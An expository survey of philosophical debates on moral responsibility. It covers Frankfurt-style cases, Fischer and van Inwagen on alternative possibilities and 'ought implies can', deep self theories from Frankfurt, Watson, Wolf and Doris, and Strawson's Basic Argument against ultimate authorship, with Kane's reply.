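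John Maier argues that Fischer cannot keep such powers while giving up alternatives. He defines a general ability as having the *option* of doing something in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances. Rachel has the general ability to speak Mandarin, for example, even when novocaine temporarily prevents her from speaking it. If determinism took away people's options, it would also take away their general abilities, and presumably their responsiveness to reasons. Cyr replies that a person can have an option without having an alternative to it. If Rachel speaks Mandarin in a deterministic world, she has the option of speaking it, whether or not she also has the option of staying silent. If she also speaks it in enough similar circumstances, she has the general ability.

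Cyr's reply removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why this kind of power should be enough for blame. In *Responsibility and Self Expression*, Fischer argues that the demand for regulative control misrepresents what we value about being responsible. He proposes instead that responsible people express themselves in what they do, and they can do that without being able to do anything else.

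### Two assassins

In his reply to Fischer's book *The Metaphysics of Free Will*, van Inwagen argued that Frankfurt's examples, whatever they show about acts, do not refute the principle that a person is responsible for a fact only if she was able, at some time, to prevent it. Fischer calls this the *principle of possible prevention*. If it is true and nobody can ever do otherwise, then nobody is responsible for any fact, and it is hard to see what responsibility would remain.

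Fischer's counterexample is "Joint Assassins". This time Sam and Jack know nothing of each other, and there is no device. Each has his own reasons for wanting the mayor dead. Their bullets strike the mayor at the same moment, and either alone would have been fatal. Neither man could have stopped the other. By van Inwagen's principle, Sam is not responsible for the fact that the mayor dies, because the mayor would have died anyway. The same holds for Jack, so the principle implies that nobody is responsible for that fact, which Fischer finds highly implausible. He concludes that both are fully responsible for it although neither could have prevented it. Fischer adds that if Sam is responsible when there are two causes, he is surely responsible in "Assassin", where his own act is the only cause.

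Van Inwagen could say that the two men are responsible together, since together they could have prevented the death. To test how much depends on the second man, we can replace Jack with a bolt of lightning that strikes the mayor at the same moment as Sam's bullet. Sam is still to blame for shooting him. It is less clear that anyone must be to blame for the fact that the mayor died at noon, since the lightning alone would have killed him. Fischer's argument is strongest where there is a second guilty person, but Frankfurt allowed that natural forces could take the place of his intervener.

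Fischer also tries to explain why the principle seems attractive. He distinguishes the *descriptive* fact that the mayor dies from the *modalized* fact that the mayor had to die. The mayor had to die because Jack would have used the device if Sam had not killed him unaided. Sam is not responsible for the modalized fact, since he did not set up the arrangement that made the death inevitable. People who confuse the two facts conclude that he is not responsible for the death either. The distinction is real and explains how someone could accept the principle by mistake, but it does not show that van Inwagen did, because his principle is explicitly about whether a person could have prevented the descriptive fact.

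One of van Inwagen's cases poses a harder problem. A man is supposed to take serum by boat to a village stricken by plague, but he gets drunk and misses the boat. Soon after leaving, the boat hits a rock and sinks, so the serum would never have arrived. Hundreds of villagers die, and van Inwagen says that the man is not responsible for the fact that they did not get the serum. Fischer agrees, but he describes another version in which the boat arrives safely and an intervener stands ready to make the man get drunk if he is about to decide against it. The man could not have delivered the serum in this version either, yet Fischer thinks he is responsible for the fact that the villagers did not get it.

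Fischer explains the difference by extending guidance control from acts to their consequences. The man's behaviour must respond to reasons, and the outcome must respond to his behaviour. In van Inwagen's version the outcome does not, because the boat sinks whatever he does. In Fischer's version, if we set aside the idle intervener, the villagers would have received the serum had the man boarded. This fits our judgments about the village, but "Joint Assassins" shows that it needs a further rule. The mayor's death responds to Sam's movements only if we also set aside Jack's bullet, which was not idle. Fischer has to say why we may ignore the bullet but not the rock, perhaps because the bullet belongs to a separate process that leads to the same result, while the rock lies on the route the serum would have taken.

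### Henry, the cat and the neurosurgeon

In his 2025 paper, van Inwagen relies instead on the argument about advice and Henry, who promised to feed van Inwagen's cat and let it starve. Set out in full, it runs:

1. If some state of affairs is a person's fault, there is something that the person should have done and did not do.
2. If someone who is deciding between A and B should do A, then "You should do A" is the right answer when she asks which to do.
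3. "You should do A" is the right answer only if she is able to do A.
4. So if something is a person's fault, that person was at some time able to act otherwise.
5. So if nobody has ever been able to act otherwise, nothing has ever been anyone's fault.

Van Inwagen argues that causing a bad outcome is not enough to be at fault for it. He imagines that Henry instead came back from West Africa with an unknown virus, harmless to people, and unwittingly gave it to the cat. Henry would then have caused the cat's death, but it would not have been his fault, because he did nothing he should not have done. Van Inwagen uses "right answer" to mean the true answer, which an adviser with false information might have no reason to give.

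The argument from advice does not rely on the principle that Frankfurt attacked. Van Inwagen thinks the principle is false if it means that a person is to blame only for acts he could have avoided. In his example, a drugged ambulance driver could not have reached the right address but was to blame for going to the wrong one. Van Inwagen also concedes, without going into it, that Frankfurt's examples may refute a more careful version of the principle. To refute the argument from advice, an example would have to show that "You should do A" can be the right answer for someone who is unable to do A.

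He tests this with two stories. In one, the President invites Henry to spend a week at Camp David, and Henry asks the ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah whether to go or to stay home and feed the cat. Appiah rightly tells him to stay. Henry is able to stay, but he goes, and the cat starves. The other story adds Nellie, a neurosurgeon who wants Henry at Camp David and will manipulate his brain to change his mind if he decides to stay. Henry never wavers in his decision to go, so Nellie never interferes.

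Van Inwagen holds that "Stay at home and feed the cat" is not the right answer in the second story. He argues that if Appiah knew all about Nellie but was not allowed to mention her, Appiah could not rightly tell Henry to do something he knew Henry was unable to do. "Go to Camp David" need not be the right answer either, because a question with two options may have no right answer.

Henry has the same thoughts in both stories and abandons the cat for the same selfish reason. Anyone who finds him equally to blame for the cat's death in both has a reason to doubt one of the first three steps. So the argument does not require Frankfurt's principle to be true, but it does require us to reject the judgment that led Frankfurt to deny the principle.

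Van Inwagen could soften the result by pointing out that Nellie acts only after Henry has decided to stay. Henry could therefore have made that decision, although he could not have carried it out, and Appiah could rightly have told him to make it. We can then blame Henry for not deciding to stay. An opponent can remove this alternative too, by having Nellie act on some earlier sign, such as a twitch, before Henry decides anything.

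### Whether blame requires that "ought" implies "can"

Fischer's main reply is to deny that "ought" implies "can", a maxim that philosophers usually trace to Kant. *The W-Defense Defended* (Capes 2024) sets out Fischer's argument, which uses another of Frankfurt's characters. Stanley deliberately keeps still. Unknown to him, someone has arranged for him to be paralysed if he shows any inclination to move. Fischer thinks that Stanley could be to blame for not moving if something morally important depended on it. If he is to blame, he should have moved. But he could not have moved, so it can be true that someone ought to do what he cannot do.

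Van Inwagen can reverse this argument. If "ought" implies "can" and Stanley could not move, then it is not true that he should have moved, and he is not to blame for keeping still. Both arguments are valid, so we have to decide whether we are more certain of the judgment about Stanley or of the maxim. Zimmerman (1993) reports in *Obligation, Responsibility and Alternate Possibilities* that Frankfurt argued we can reject the principle about alternatives and keep the maxim. That commits Frankfurt to saying that people can be to blame even when it is false that they ought to have acted otherwise.

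According to *How To Motivate The Maxim That 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, David Copp bases the maxim partly on fairness and partly on the point of having moral requirements, and Fischer rejects both arguments. Capes gives an example in which two people on a beach see a child drowning. Sandy can swim out to her, but George is recovering from heart surgery and can't. It would be reasonable to expect Sandy, but not George, to rescue the child, and the obvious explanation is that George is unable to do it.

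In that example, George's inability also explains why he stays on the beach. Suppose instead that he has forgotten his operation, believes he could easily save the child and can't be bothered to get up. He is still unable to save her, but we blame him. Capes would say that we blame him for not trying, which he could have done. Capes says the same of Stanley, who could at least have tried to move or seriously considered it. He treats Frankfurt's other examples similarly. In one, a hidden neuroscientist would have forced Jones to break a promise if Jones had not decided to break it himself. In Capes's view, Jones is to blame for deciding *on his own* to break it, which he could have avoided. Kane and Michael Otsuka find this distinction artificial. Capes replies that it follows from two plausible principles: we may blame people only for what we could reasonably have expected them not to do,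 and we cannot reasonably expect people to avoid what they cannot avoid.

Capes's solution allows that Jones may deserve as much blame as he would if there were no neuroscientist. If so, Capes and Fischer can agree about what Sam did, why he did it and how much blame he deserves, and disagree only about whether to call him blameworthy for killing the mayor or for killing the mayor on his own. By Chalmers's test, that dispute is mostly verbal. Their disagreement is more than verbal when a person has no alternative of any kind. Determinism might leave George unable even to try, and Capes's principles would then excuse him completely, while Fischer would still blame him.

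Frankfurt's examples support Fischer only indirectly, because each seems to leave the agent some small alternative, if only showing an inclination that would have set off the device. Fischer called these *flickers of freedom*. He argues that they are too slight to be what makes anyone responsible, and it does seem strange for Sam's guilt to depend on whether he could have twitched. But even if the flicker isn't what makes Sam guilty, it doesn't follow that he would be guilty without it.

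Someone could also reject step 1 of van Inwagen's argument. *Blameworthiness Implies 'Ought not'* (Chevarie-Cossette 2024) defends that step against philosophers who think that a person can be blameworthy despite doing everything he had to do. A man might pull a drowning woman out of the sea only to steal her necklace. We think badly of him, although he ought to have pulled her out. This example shows that we can condemn a person's motives without condemning the act, but it does little for Fischer. We can still say that the man should not have been planning a theft, and Henry is supposed to be at fault for the death of the cat, not for his motives.

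A more promising objection targets step 2, which connects the "should" of blame with the "should" of advice. Bradley (2024) argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the meaning of "ought" shifts with the purpose of the conversation. When a student admits to a professor, three minutes before the deadline, that he went to the cinema instead of writing his paper, the professor can truly say that he ought to hand it in, as a statement of an ideal or as a reproach, but the remark would be useless as advice. Van Inwagen rejects any such division. If the two kinds of "ought" differed, he says, an advice columnist could be right to tell a reader to do something that a correct moral principle forbids.

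Even if Bradley is right, Fischer gains less than one might expect. In Bradley's theory the "ought" of advice always implies "can", and the "ought" of blame implies it too, unless the person is to blame for the inability. Van Inwagen already allows for that exception by tracing the ambulance driver's fault back to the drug. So he could drop advice from his argument and appeal to Bradley's rule about blame. But in most of Bradley's examples, as in George's, the inability explains the failure, so they are not a clear guide to the case of Henry, whose failure has nothing to do with Nellie.

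A compatibilist has another reply, which Fischer has chosen not to rely on. If advice requires only that the person would succeed if she chose to follow it, Henry can still feed the cat under determinism. Only Nellie makes him unable to, because with her in the story he would fail even if he decided to stay. Someone like David Lewis could therefore accept all five steps and remain a compatibilist. Fischer wants his theory to hold even if the Consequence Argument is sound, so he has to find a fault in the first three steps.

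Van Inwagen's view has a problem of its own, because he has argued that people are rarely able to do otherwise even if determinism is false. In *When the Will Is Free*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) discuss his example of Nightingale, who longs for a telephone call and has no wish to ignore the phone when it rings. Van Inwagen held that Nightingale cannot refrain from answering. He thought the same of people who do what seems the only sensible thing, and concluded that we are able to do otherwise only in a few situations, as when duty conflicts with desire or we must choose between values that we cannot compare. Fischer and Ravizza doubt that incompatibilists have to accept this conclusion. They also argue that anyone who accepts it and thinks responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise cannot give a satisfying theory of accountability.

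The greedy treasurer shows the difficulty, since she apparently never hesitated either. If she was like Nightingale in this, she was unable to leave the money alone, and van Inwagen could blame her for the loss only if she had hesitated on some earlier occasion and taken a step towards becoming a person who would not hesitate. There may have been no such occasion, and few people who blame her would think to look for one. Fischer doesn't need one, because he can blame her for the theft itself.

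## Authorship as acting from one's own values and reasons

Fischer can blame the greedy treasurer without showing that she could have done otherwise, as long as her theft came from a process of her own. But he and Ravizza hold that a process is hers only if she accepts that she is a fair target of resentment for how she uses it, so "her own" already includes part of what a theory of blame has to explain. Other theories, often called *deep self views*, try to explain what makes a choice a person's own only by how it fits with the rest of her mind. None of them requires ultimate authorship, since a person can act from her deepest values without being responsible for having them.

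### The willing and the unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known theory of this kind in 1971. Dogs and small children act on their desires. Frankfurt thought persons differ because they also have desires about their desires. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. It may be clever at getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

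Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction, tries everything to resist it and always fails. The willing addict is delighted with his, and if the craving faded he would do what he could to bring it back. The wanton addict has no view about his addiction. Frankfurt thinks the unwilling addict takes the drug against his will, because he sides with his desire to abstain. The willing addict takes it of his own free will, and may be responsible for taking it, because the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

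Sripada (2017) explains in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that these cases separate control from self-expression, which usually go together. Neither man controls whether he takes the drug, but only the willing addict expresses himself in taking it. If responsibility requires control, as Fischer thinks, both men have an excuse, but if it requires only self-expression, the willing addict has none. Many people think worse of the willing addict, though they may be objecting to his attitude rather than blaming him for an injection he could not have refused.

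Frankfurt's theory fills a gap in Schlick's. Schlick called mental illness an inner compulsion, but he had defined freedom as acting on one's desires, which makes it hard to see how a desire could compel anyone. Frankfurt can say that a desire is an obstacle to a person when it moves her although she wants to be moved by a different one.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why a desire should count as more truly a person's own just because it is about another desire. Second-order volitions are desires too, so they only add competitors to a conflict. Someone could also be a wanton about them, not caring which won. Appealing to a third-order desire raises the same question again, and so on without end. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress and replied that a person can end it by identifying *decisively* with a desire, because her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves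 nothing more to ask. Watson thinks this is arbitrary if it means only that she refuses to go any higher. If it means more, then her commitment makes the desire hers, and the hierarchy is unnecessary.

The case of the greedy treasurer shows another weakness in Frankfurt's theory. Frankfurt allows that a wanton can plan well. Suppose the treasurer planned the theft carefully but never asked herself whether she wanted greed to move her. On the theory, the theft would then be less her own than if she had thought about her greed and approved of it. But it seems the club's members could resent her partly because she never asked herself this.

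### Wanting and valuing

Watson distinguishes between desires and values instead of between orders of desire. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing, and people sometimes want what they don't value at all. He imagines a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The mother sees nothing in favour of drowning the baby, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. Upbringing can produce similar conflicts. Someone raised to feel that divorce is wicked may recoil from it even though he sees no reason to stay married.

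Roughly, a person's values are the principles and aims that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, make up a good and defensible life. Her *valuational system* consists of the considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, lead her to judge what she should do all things considered. Her *motivational system* consists of the considerations that actually move her to act. She is a free agent to the extent that her values govern what moves her. Watson thinks that only God, as traditionally conceived, could be wholly free in this sense, and that human beings are "only more or less free agents, typically less".

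This account has an answer to the regress. A person can reject some of her values, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she rejected them all, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. So we can ask whether she stands behind a particular desire, but not whether she stands behind her values as a whole. Watson also answers Isaiah Berlin, who asked how, if determinism is true, we could have a reason to blame ordinary people that would not apply equally to kleptomaniacs. Watson replies that a kleptomaniac's desires to steal might arise quite randomly. We think her unfree because they move her regardless of what she values, and determinism does not put everyone in that position.

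Watson concedes in a footnote that his distinction does not separate compulsion from ordinary weakness of will. Suppose a treasurer judges that, on balance, she should leave the money alone, but takes it because she can't stop thinking about a car she wants. Like the kleptomaniac, she acts on a desire that conflicts with her values, so neither theft is a free action by Watson's test. Yet most people would blame the treasurer, perhaps more than if she had seen nothing wrong with stealing. The obvious way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether each woman could have resisted, but that is a question about control, which a theory of self-expression was supposed to avoid.

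People also seem responsible for some acts that their deep selves do not govern. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, list three sorts of case. Some people are negligent, like a host who doesn't salt her icy path before a party. Some act on a whim. Others resemble Huckleberry Finn, who helps a slave escape despite believing that he ought to turn him in, and who seems to deserve praise for acting against his own judgment. *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* calls these cases false negatives, because deep self views fail to count people as responsible when they seem to be. It also describes false positives, using Susan Wolf's example of a dictator's son.

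### The dictator's son

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagines JoJo, the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic ruler of a small, undeveloped country. As a child JoJo spends his days with his father and admires him, and he grows up to send people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to do this, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a firm yes. He therefore passes both Frankfurt's test and Watson's. Wolf nevertheless doubts that he is responsible, since it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have become anything else.

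Wolf proposes that a responsible agent must be *sane*, and she thinks that JoJo is not. She rejects the explanation that he is not responsible because he did not create his own deep self, since nobody could meet that requirement. Her model of sanity is the M'Naghten rule in criminal law, which asks whether the accused knew what he was doing and knew that it was wrong. She interprets the second part as an ability to know the difference between right and wrong. None of us could help acquiring our values, but most of us can notice when they are mistaken, and she thinks that JoJo's upbringing has left him unable to do so. For similar reasons, she does not regard some slaveholders, Nazis and male chauvinists, whose societies taught them values they could not help having, as fully responsible.

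In later work Wolf described the requirement as an ability to recognise what is right and act on it. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons is already using this ability, so she can deserve praise even if she could not have done otherwise. Someone who does wrong has the ability, and so can deserve blame, only if he could have done right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Wolf among the philosophers who question whether praise and blame require the same capacities. Her view is close to Fischer's on praise and closer to van Inwagen's on blame, and she has to explain why determinism would not take the ability away from every wrongdoer.

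Faraci and Shoemaker doubted that people share Wolf's judgment about JoJo, because their own students had accepted it only after much coaxing. They wrote three versions of the story and gave each to thirty students at Bowling Green State University, who rated how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The first version did not mention his childhood, and his average score was 5.8. The second was close to Wolf's own but added that the country was entirely cut off from the outside world, and the average fell to 4.77. In the third, JoJo spent a year abroad at 21, learned that other leaders treat their subjects with respect, and then went home and behaved as before. The average was 4.93, not significantly different from the score for the second version.

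So people blamed JoJo less because of his childhood, but still blamed him a good deal. Faraci and Shoemaker conclude that Wolf has not shown that deep self views need a sanity condition. They argue that JoJo doesn't know cruelty is wrong, but that this is different from being unable to know it, and that people may think he should have worked it out. The samples were small, and what students think does not settle what is fair. But Wolf's argument began from the judgment that JoJo is not responsible, so it matters if few people share that judgment.

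The results are also awkward for the deep self views that Faraci and Shoemaker wanted to defend. JoJo acts from his deepest values in all three versions, so these views give no reason to blame him less in any of them. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that an act can be more or less a person's own, and that JoJo's cruelty is less fully his because he would have found it so hard to learn better. But that difficulty concerns what he was able to do, which was Wolf's point, and not how well his acts fit his values.

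### Attributable, answerable, accountable

Perhaps JoJo's cruelty is entirely his own, yet holding him to account for it is still unfair. Watson allowed for this possibility in a later essay, *Two Faces of Responsibility*, by separating attributability from accountability. JoJo's orders show that he is cruel. Whether we may demand that he show his subjects respect is a separate question, which depends partly on whether he can understand the demand.

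David Shoemaker has since added a third sense, *answerability*. Applied to the greedy treasurer, the three senses raise different questions:

- **Attributability.** Does the theft express her character or values, so that we can call her greedy because of it?
- **Answerability.** Does the theft reflect her judgment about her reasons, so that it makes sense to ask her to justify it?
- **Accountability.** Is it fair for the members to demand that she should have respected their claims, and to resent or penalise her because she didn't?

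These do not always occur together. A mother may go on loving a son who has committed terrible crimes, although she sees no reason to and would stop if she could. Her love expresses something deep in her, but asking her to justify it would be pointless because it does not depend on her judgment. A psychopath may be able to explain that he cheated his sister because he needed the money and did not mind losing her trust. He is answerable for what he did, but if he cannot see that her interests give him any reason to act, it may be unfair to resent him for ignoring them.

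Frankfurt's theory and Watson's early theory both support attributability. Watson's usually supports answerability too, since people can defend their judgments about what is worth doing. Neither explains why it would be fair to hold the person to account, because neither requires her to have been able to understand or meet the demand she violated. Wolf's condition partly explains why it would be fair. If the treasurer was able to see that the theft was wrong and to act on that, the members were not demanding the impossible.

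How much the other two theories leave out depends on what blame is. If the treasurer's contempt was really her own, that may be enough to justify resentment, but prison is harder to justify without knowing what she was able to do. So the members might be right to think her greedy and to feel hurt by her, even if it is unclear whether a court should punish her.

### Acting for reasons one does not know

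The addicts, JoJo and the treasurer all know what moves them, but John Doris (2018) argues in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* that people often don't. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper can gain several percentage points in some elections, though hardly any voter would give the order of the names as a reason for their choice. In a study by Bateson and colleagues, which Doris (2016) describes in *Talking to Our Selves*, members of a university department paid for their coffee through an honesty box. They paid nearly three times as much for each litre of milk used when the payment instructions had a picture of eyes as when they had a picture of flowers. The eyes probably reminded people that others might be watching, but Doris thinks people were unaware of the influence.

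People are also good at explaining choices they did not make. Doris reports a study in which Hall and colleagues asked passers-by in a Swedish park how far they agreed with twelve moral statements. The researchers then secretly reversed some of the statements and asked participants to read them out and explain their positions. Participants noticed the change in only 47 per cent of cases, and 53 per cent of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had originally said. The study shows that a fluent and sincere explanation of one's motives is poor evidence that the explanation is right, though it does not show that people are usually wrong about their motives.

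Doris uses such findings to build a sceptical argument. He calls a cause of someone's behaviour a *defeater* if she would not accept it as a reason for what she did.

1. If a defeater produced the behaviour, the person did not exercise morally responsible agency.
2. For any particular act, we cannot confidently rule out a defeater.
3. Since blame can burden people unjustly, we should treat someone as responsible only if we can confidently rule out a defeater.
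4. So we are never justified in treating anyone as responsible.

This argument does not depend on determinism, or on how common defeaters are. Doris admits that nobody knows how common they are, and that many famous findings in social psychology have failed to replicate. He replies that if one effect disappeared he could cite others, and that the second step requires only a realistic chance that a defeater was at work. He also argues that small effects matter, because an effect that is small on average may still have decided some individual cases.

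The first step is doubtful when the arbitrary cause only tips the balance. Suppose a voter likes two candidates equally and detests a third. If the order of the names leads her to choose one of the two she likes, she still votes for that candidate for her own reasons, and it would be odd to say the vote is not hers. The same goes for a colleague who thinks everyone should pay for coffee and remembers to pay because of the eyes. The argument is more worrying when the cause makes someone do what she has no reason to do, or reverses what she would otherwise have done.

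Doris rejects the sceptical conclusion, which he blames on *reflectivism*, the view that people exercise responsible agency only when they reflect accurately on their own motives. Like Watson, he thinks that a person directs her own behaviour when it expresses her values, but he holds that she need not know what those values are. For Doris, values are desires that reliably motivate a person, that she lets guide her plans, and that she would be willing to use in defending those plans. In his example, a man makes a cruel remark and believes that he is only being honest. If he really wanted to be cruel, the remark expresses what matters to him, and the person he hurt can hold him responsible for it. Similarly, if the treasurer tells herself that she is only borrowing the money but has no intention of paying it back, the theft is still her own.

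Since people can be wrong about their own values, Doris thinks we should look for patterns in what they say and do over time. Friends, old lovers and therapists may see a pattern that the person has missed. When someone's behaviour keeps fitting a value, it becomes more likely that she holds the value than that a long series of defeaters happened to produce the same behaviour. *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values* (Vargas 2018) describes agency, on Doris's view, as a product of social and collaborative practices rather than accurate individual reflection.

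This is a good reply to the worry about self-ignorance, but it works less well for single acts. If a treasurer steals once after twenty honest years, there is no pattern of greed, and Doris admits that we may be justified in holding people responsible less often than we would like. In *Why Value Values?*, Murray objects that the account also has trouble with mistakes and forgetting. A treasurer who forgets to lock the cash box may express none of her values, yet the members could reasonably blame her when the money disappears. Doris allows that there are other ways of exercising responsible agency, so he need not say that she is blameless, but he then needs another theory to explain why she is to blame.

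Doris also thinks people's values explain why they *deserve* our reactions. He is angry with an executive who spends a million dollars redecorating his office while his company is failing, and he admires a man who gives a tenth of his disability payments to charity. Each man's conduct shows what he cares about. But JoJo's conduct does so just as clearly, and we cannot tell from Doris's account of values whether JoJo deserves to suffer for it. People who are ignorant of themselves may still author their actions, but only in the sense that the actions are attributable to them.

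### The four treasurers

The table shows whether the withdrawal is the treasurer's own act under each account, in each of the four versions of her story. The entries are based on the assumption that both greedy treasurers are content to be greedy and think the car matters more than the members' money. The last row gives the usual verdict on blame.

| | Gunpoint | Delusion | Greed | Childhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
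| **Frankfurt:** she is moved by the desire she wants to be moved by | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Watson (1975):** she acts on what she values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Wolf:** she can also recognise what is right and act on it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless the abuse destroyed this ability |
| **Doris:** she expresses her values, knowingly or not | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Would most people blame her?** | No | No | Yes | They hesitate |

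The treasurer at gunpoint would rather not have met the robber, but since she has, she wants her desire to live to prevail over her loyalty to the club. Handing over the money expresses this preference, and there is nothing wrong with it. The deluded treasurer's act expresses concern for the members, and she has an excuse because she doesn't know what is really happening. In both cases the withdrawal can be the treasurer's own without her being to blame for it, so the cases don't refute the accounts that answer "yes". Those accounts only need a separate theory of excuses.

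The verdicts on greed are less secure because they depend on her being content with her greed. If she despised it and thought the theft was a mistake even as she committed it, Frankfurt and Watson would have to say that the act was not fully hers, though most people would still blame her.

None of the accounts explains why people hesitate over the treasurer with the abusive childhood, who differs from the other greedy treasurer only in her past. Wolf could excuse her if the beatings had left her unable to see that theft is wrong, but that is not part of the story. People hesitate because of how she came to be greedy, and all four accounts start from the values she already has.

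## Ultimate authorship and the case that nobody has it

A theory could explain why people hesitate to blame the treasurer, given her terrible childhood, by requiring ultimate authorship. Under this requirement, she must be responsible not only for her choice but also for whatever made her choose as she did. Galen Strawson argues that nobody could meet this requirement. If he is right, and if accountability depends on meeting it, philosophers who ask about authorship instead of free will face the old problem again in a worse form.

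### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, sets out what he calls the *Basic Argument*. It concerns things people do for reasons, as opposed to reflexes and mindless habits. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
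3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and must have succeeded in bringing it about.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some principles of choice, such as preferences or ideals. Call these P1.
5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must also be truly responsible for having P1, so she must have chosen P1 too.
6. To choose P1 she needed earlier principles, P2, which she must also have chosen, and so on without end.
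7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what she does.

Suppose the treasurer became greedy on purpose. At nineteen she decided her scruples were holding her back and trained herself to ignore them, because she already admired ruthless people. If she had cultivated that admiration too, something about her at fifteen made her want to. Sooner or later we reach a child whose character came from her genes and from how other people treated her.

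Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but argues that the changes they attempt, and how far they succeed, depend on what they were already like. Chance may also play a part, but people are no more responsible for chance than for their genes. The argument therefore works whether or not determinism is true. Strawson agrees with the deflationists that determinism is irrelevant to responsibility, but his reason should alarm them, since no discovery in physics could rescue responsibility from the Basic Argument.

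Even atheists can believe in "true" responsibility, the kind that would make the idea of a just hell intelligible. Strawson thinks most people do believe in it, because of how it feels to choose. In his example, you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake when you see someone collecting for Oxfam outside the shop. What you do with the money seems entirely up to you. Strawson says this feeling survives even in people who accept the Basic Argument. Nearly all the students he had discussed it with accepted it, and in fifteen years only two, both religious, had rejected it.

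Strawson thinks that without self-creation, punishing people for their actions is exactly as just as punishing them for their natural hair colour. But actions, unlike natural hair colour, can depend on what a person expects to happen, and that difference matters to everyone else in the debate. The treasurer would have left the money alone if she had expected an audit, but her natural hair colour would have been the same. Strawson can reply that she did not choose her sensitivity to audits either. Even so, the difference gives the club a reason to speak to her about the theft but not about her hair.

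### Must we answer for what we are?

The Basic Argument depends mainly on its second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele objects that theories of free action are often meant to explain how an act can be up to someone when her character is not. A defender of the Basic Argument finds it hard to believe that she can be responsible for an act if *nothing* that contributed to it was up to her. But this assumes a good deal. The treasurer's calculation that nobody would check the books before spring contributed to the theft, and she made that calculation. Strawson counts it as never up to her only because she did not also make herself.

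Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that some of our ordinary ideas support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it, which weakens Strawson's case. We pity wrongdoers for their upbringing. But few people admire a generous woman less when they learn that generous parents raised her, even though, like the treasurer, she did not choose her parents.

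In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson describes two conflicting views that both lie deep in ordinary thought. On the Relevance View, we must somehow be responsible for what we are in order to be responsible for what we do. Kant held this view and concluded that people must make their own characters good or evil. On the Irrelevance View, we are responsible as long as we know what we are doing when we choose. Strawson thinks this second conviction is too strong for argument to dislodge. He still thinks it is mistaken, because which reasons finally persuade us depends on a mental nature we did not create.

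Some people try to avoid this conclusion by separating the self from its character. On this view, the self considers the treasurer's greed and her conscience, then decides between them. C. A. Campbell, who criticised Schlick, held a similar view. Strawson asks why the self decides as it does. If it decides because of what it is like, it has a nature of its own, and we must ask where that nature came from. If nothing about the self explains the decision, it is hard to see how it deserves credit for it.

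### Kane: choices that make the chooser

Robert Kane, the libertarian who thinks there is more to free will than the ability to do otherwise, accepts that we must answer for what we are and argues that we can. In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood*, Kane (2009) imagines the trial of a young man who beat a robbery victim to death. As we hear how his parents neglected him and others abused him, we direct some of our anger at them instead. But we still wonder whether he had any part in becoming what he is.

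Under Kane's condition of *ultimate responsibility*, a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if she is responsible for anything that is a sufficient reason, cause or motive for it. If the treasurer's greed was enough to explain the theft, she must be at least partly responsible for her greed, because of things she did voluntarily in the past. Strawson's regress follows unless some of those earlier acts had no sufficient cause or motive. Kane calls such acts *self-forming actions*. They are undetermined, and the person could have done otherwise. Most free acts instead come from a character that a few self-forming actions helped to produce.

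Kane thinks self-forming actions occur when people are torn. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She feels she should stop and call for help, but her ambition makes her want to go on. Kane suggests that such a conflict stirs up a kind of chaos in the brain, which makes it sensitive to undetermined events in individual neurons. In his account, one network of neurons carries her moral reasons and another her ambitious ones, and each interferes with the other like background noise. She makes her choice when one of the networks reaches a threshold.

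The standard objection is that this makes her choice a matter of luck. If the effort turns out well, Strawson asks, "why am I not merely lucky?" Van Inwagen imagines God rolling history back to just before an undetermined choice and letting it run again. On some replays the businesswoman stops to help, and on others she walks on. She is exactly the same up to the moment of choice, with the same reasons and the same effort, so nothing about her seems to explain the difference.

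Kane replies that an undetermined outcome can still be a person's own doing. Suppose a husband, furious with his wife, swings his arm down on her favourite glass table, and events in his nerves leave it undetermined whether the blow will be hard enough to break it. If the table breaks, he can hardly say that chance broke it, because he was trying to break it and succeeded. Kane says the businesswoman is trying to do two things at once, so whichever she chooses, she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons she then endorses.

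Some object that nobody notices making two efforts at once. He answers that we also don't notice the brain processing the features of a visual scene along separate pathways. He concedes that the interference reduces her control over each option. But he adds that it comes from her own will, and that if she felt no resistance to going on to the meeting, she would have no real possibility of choosing to help.

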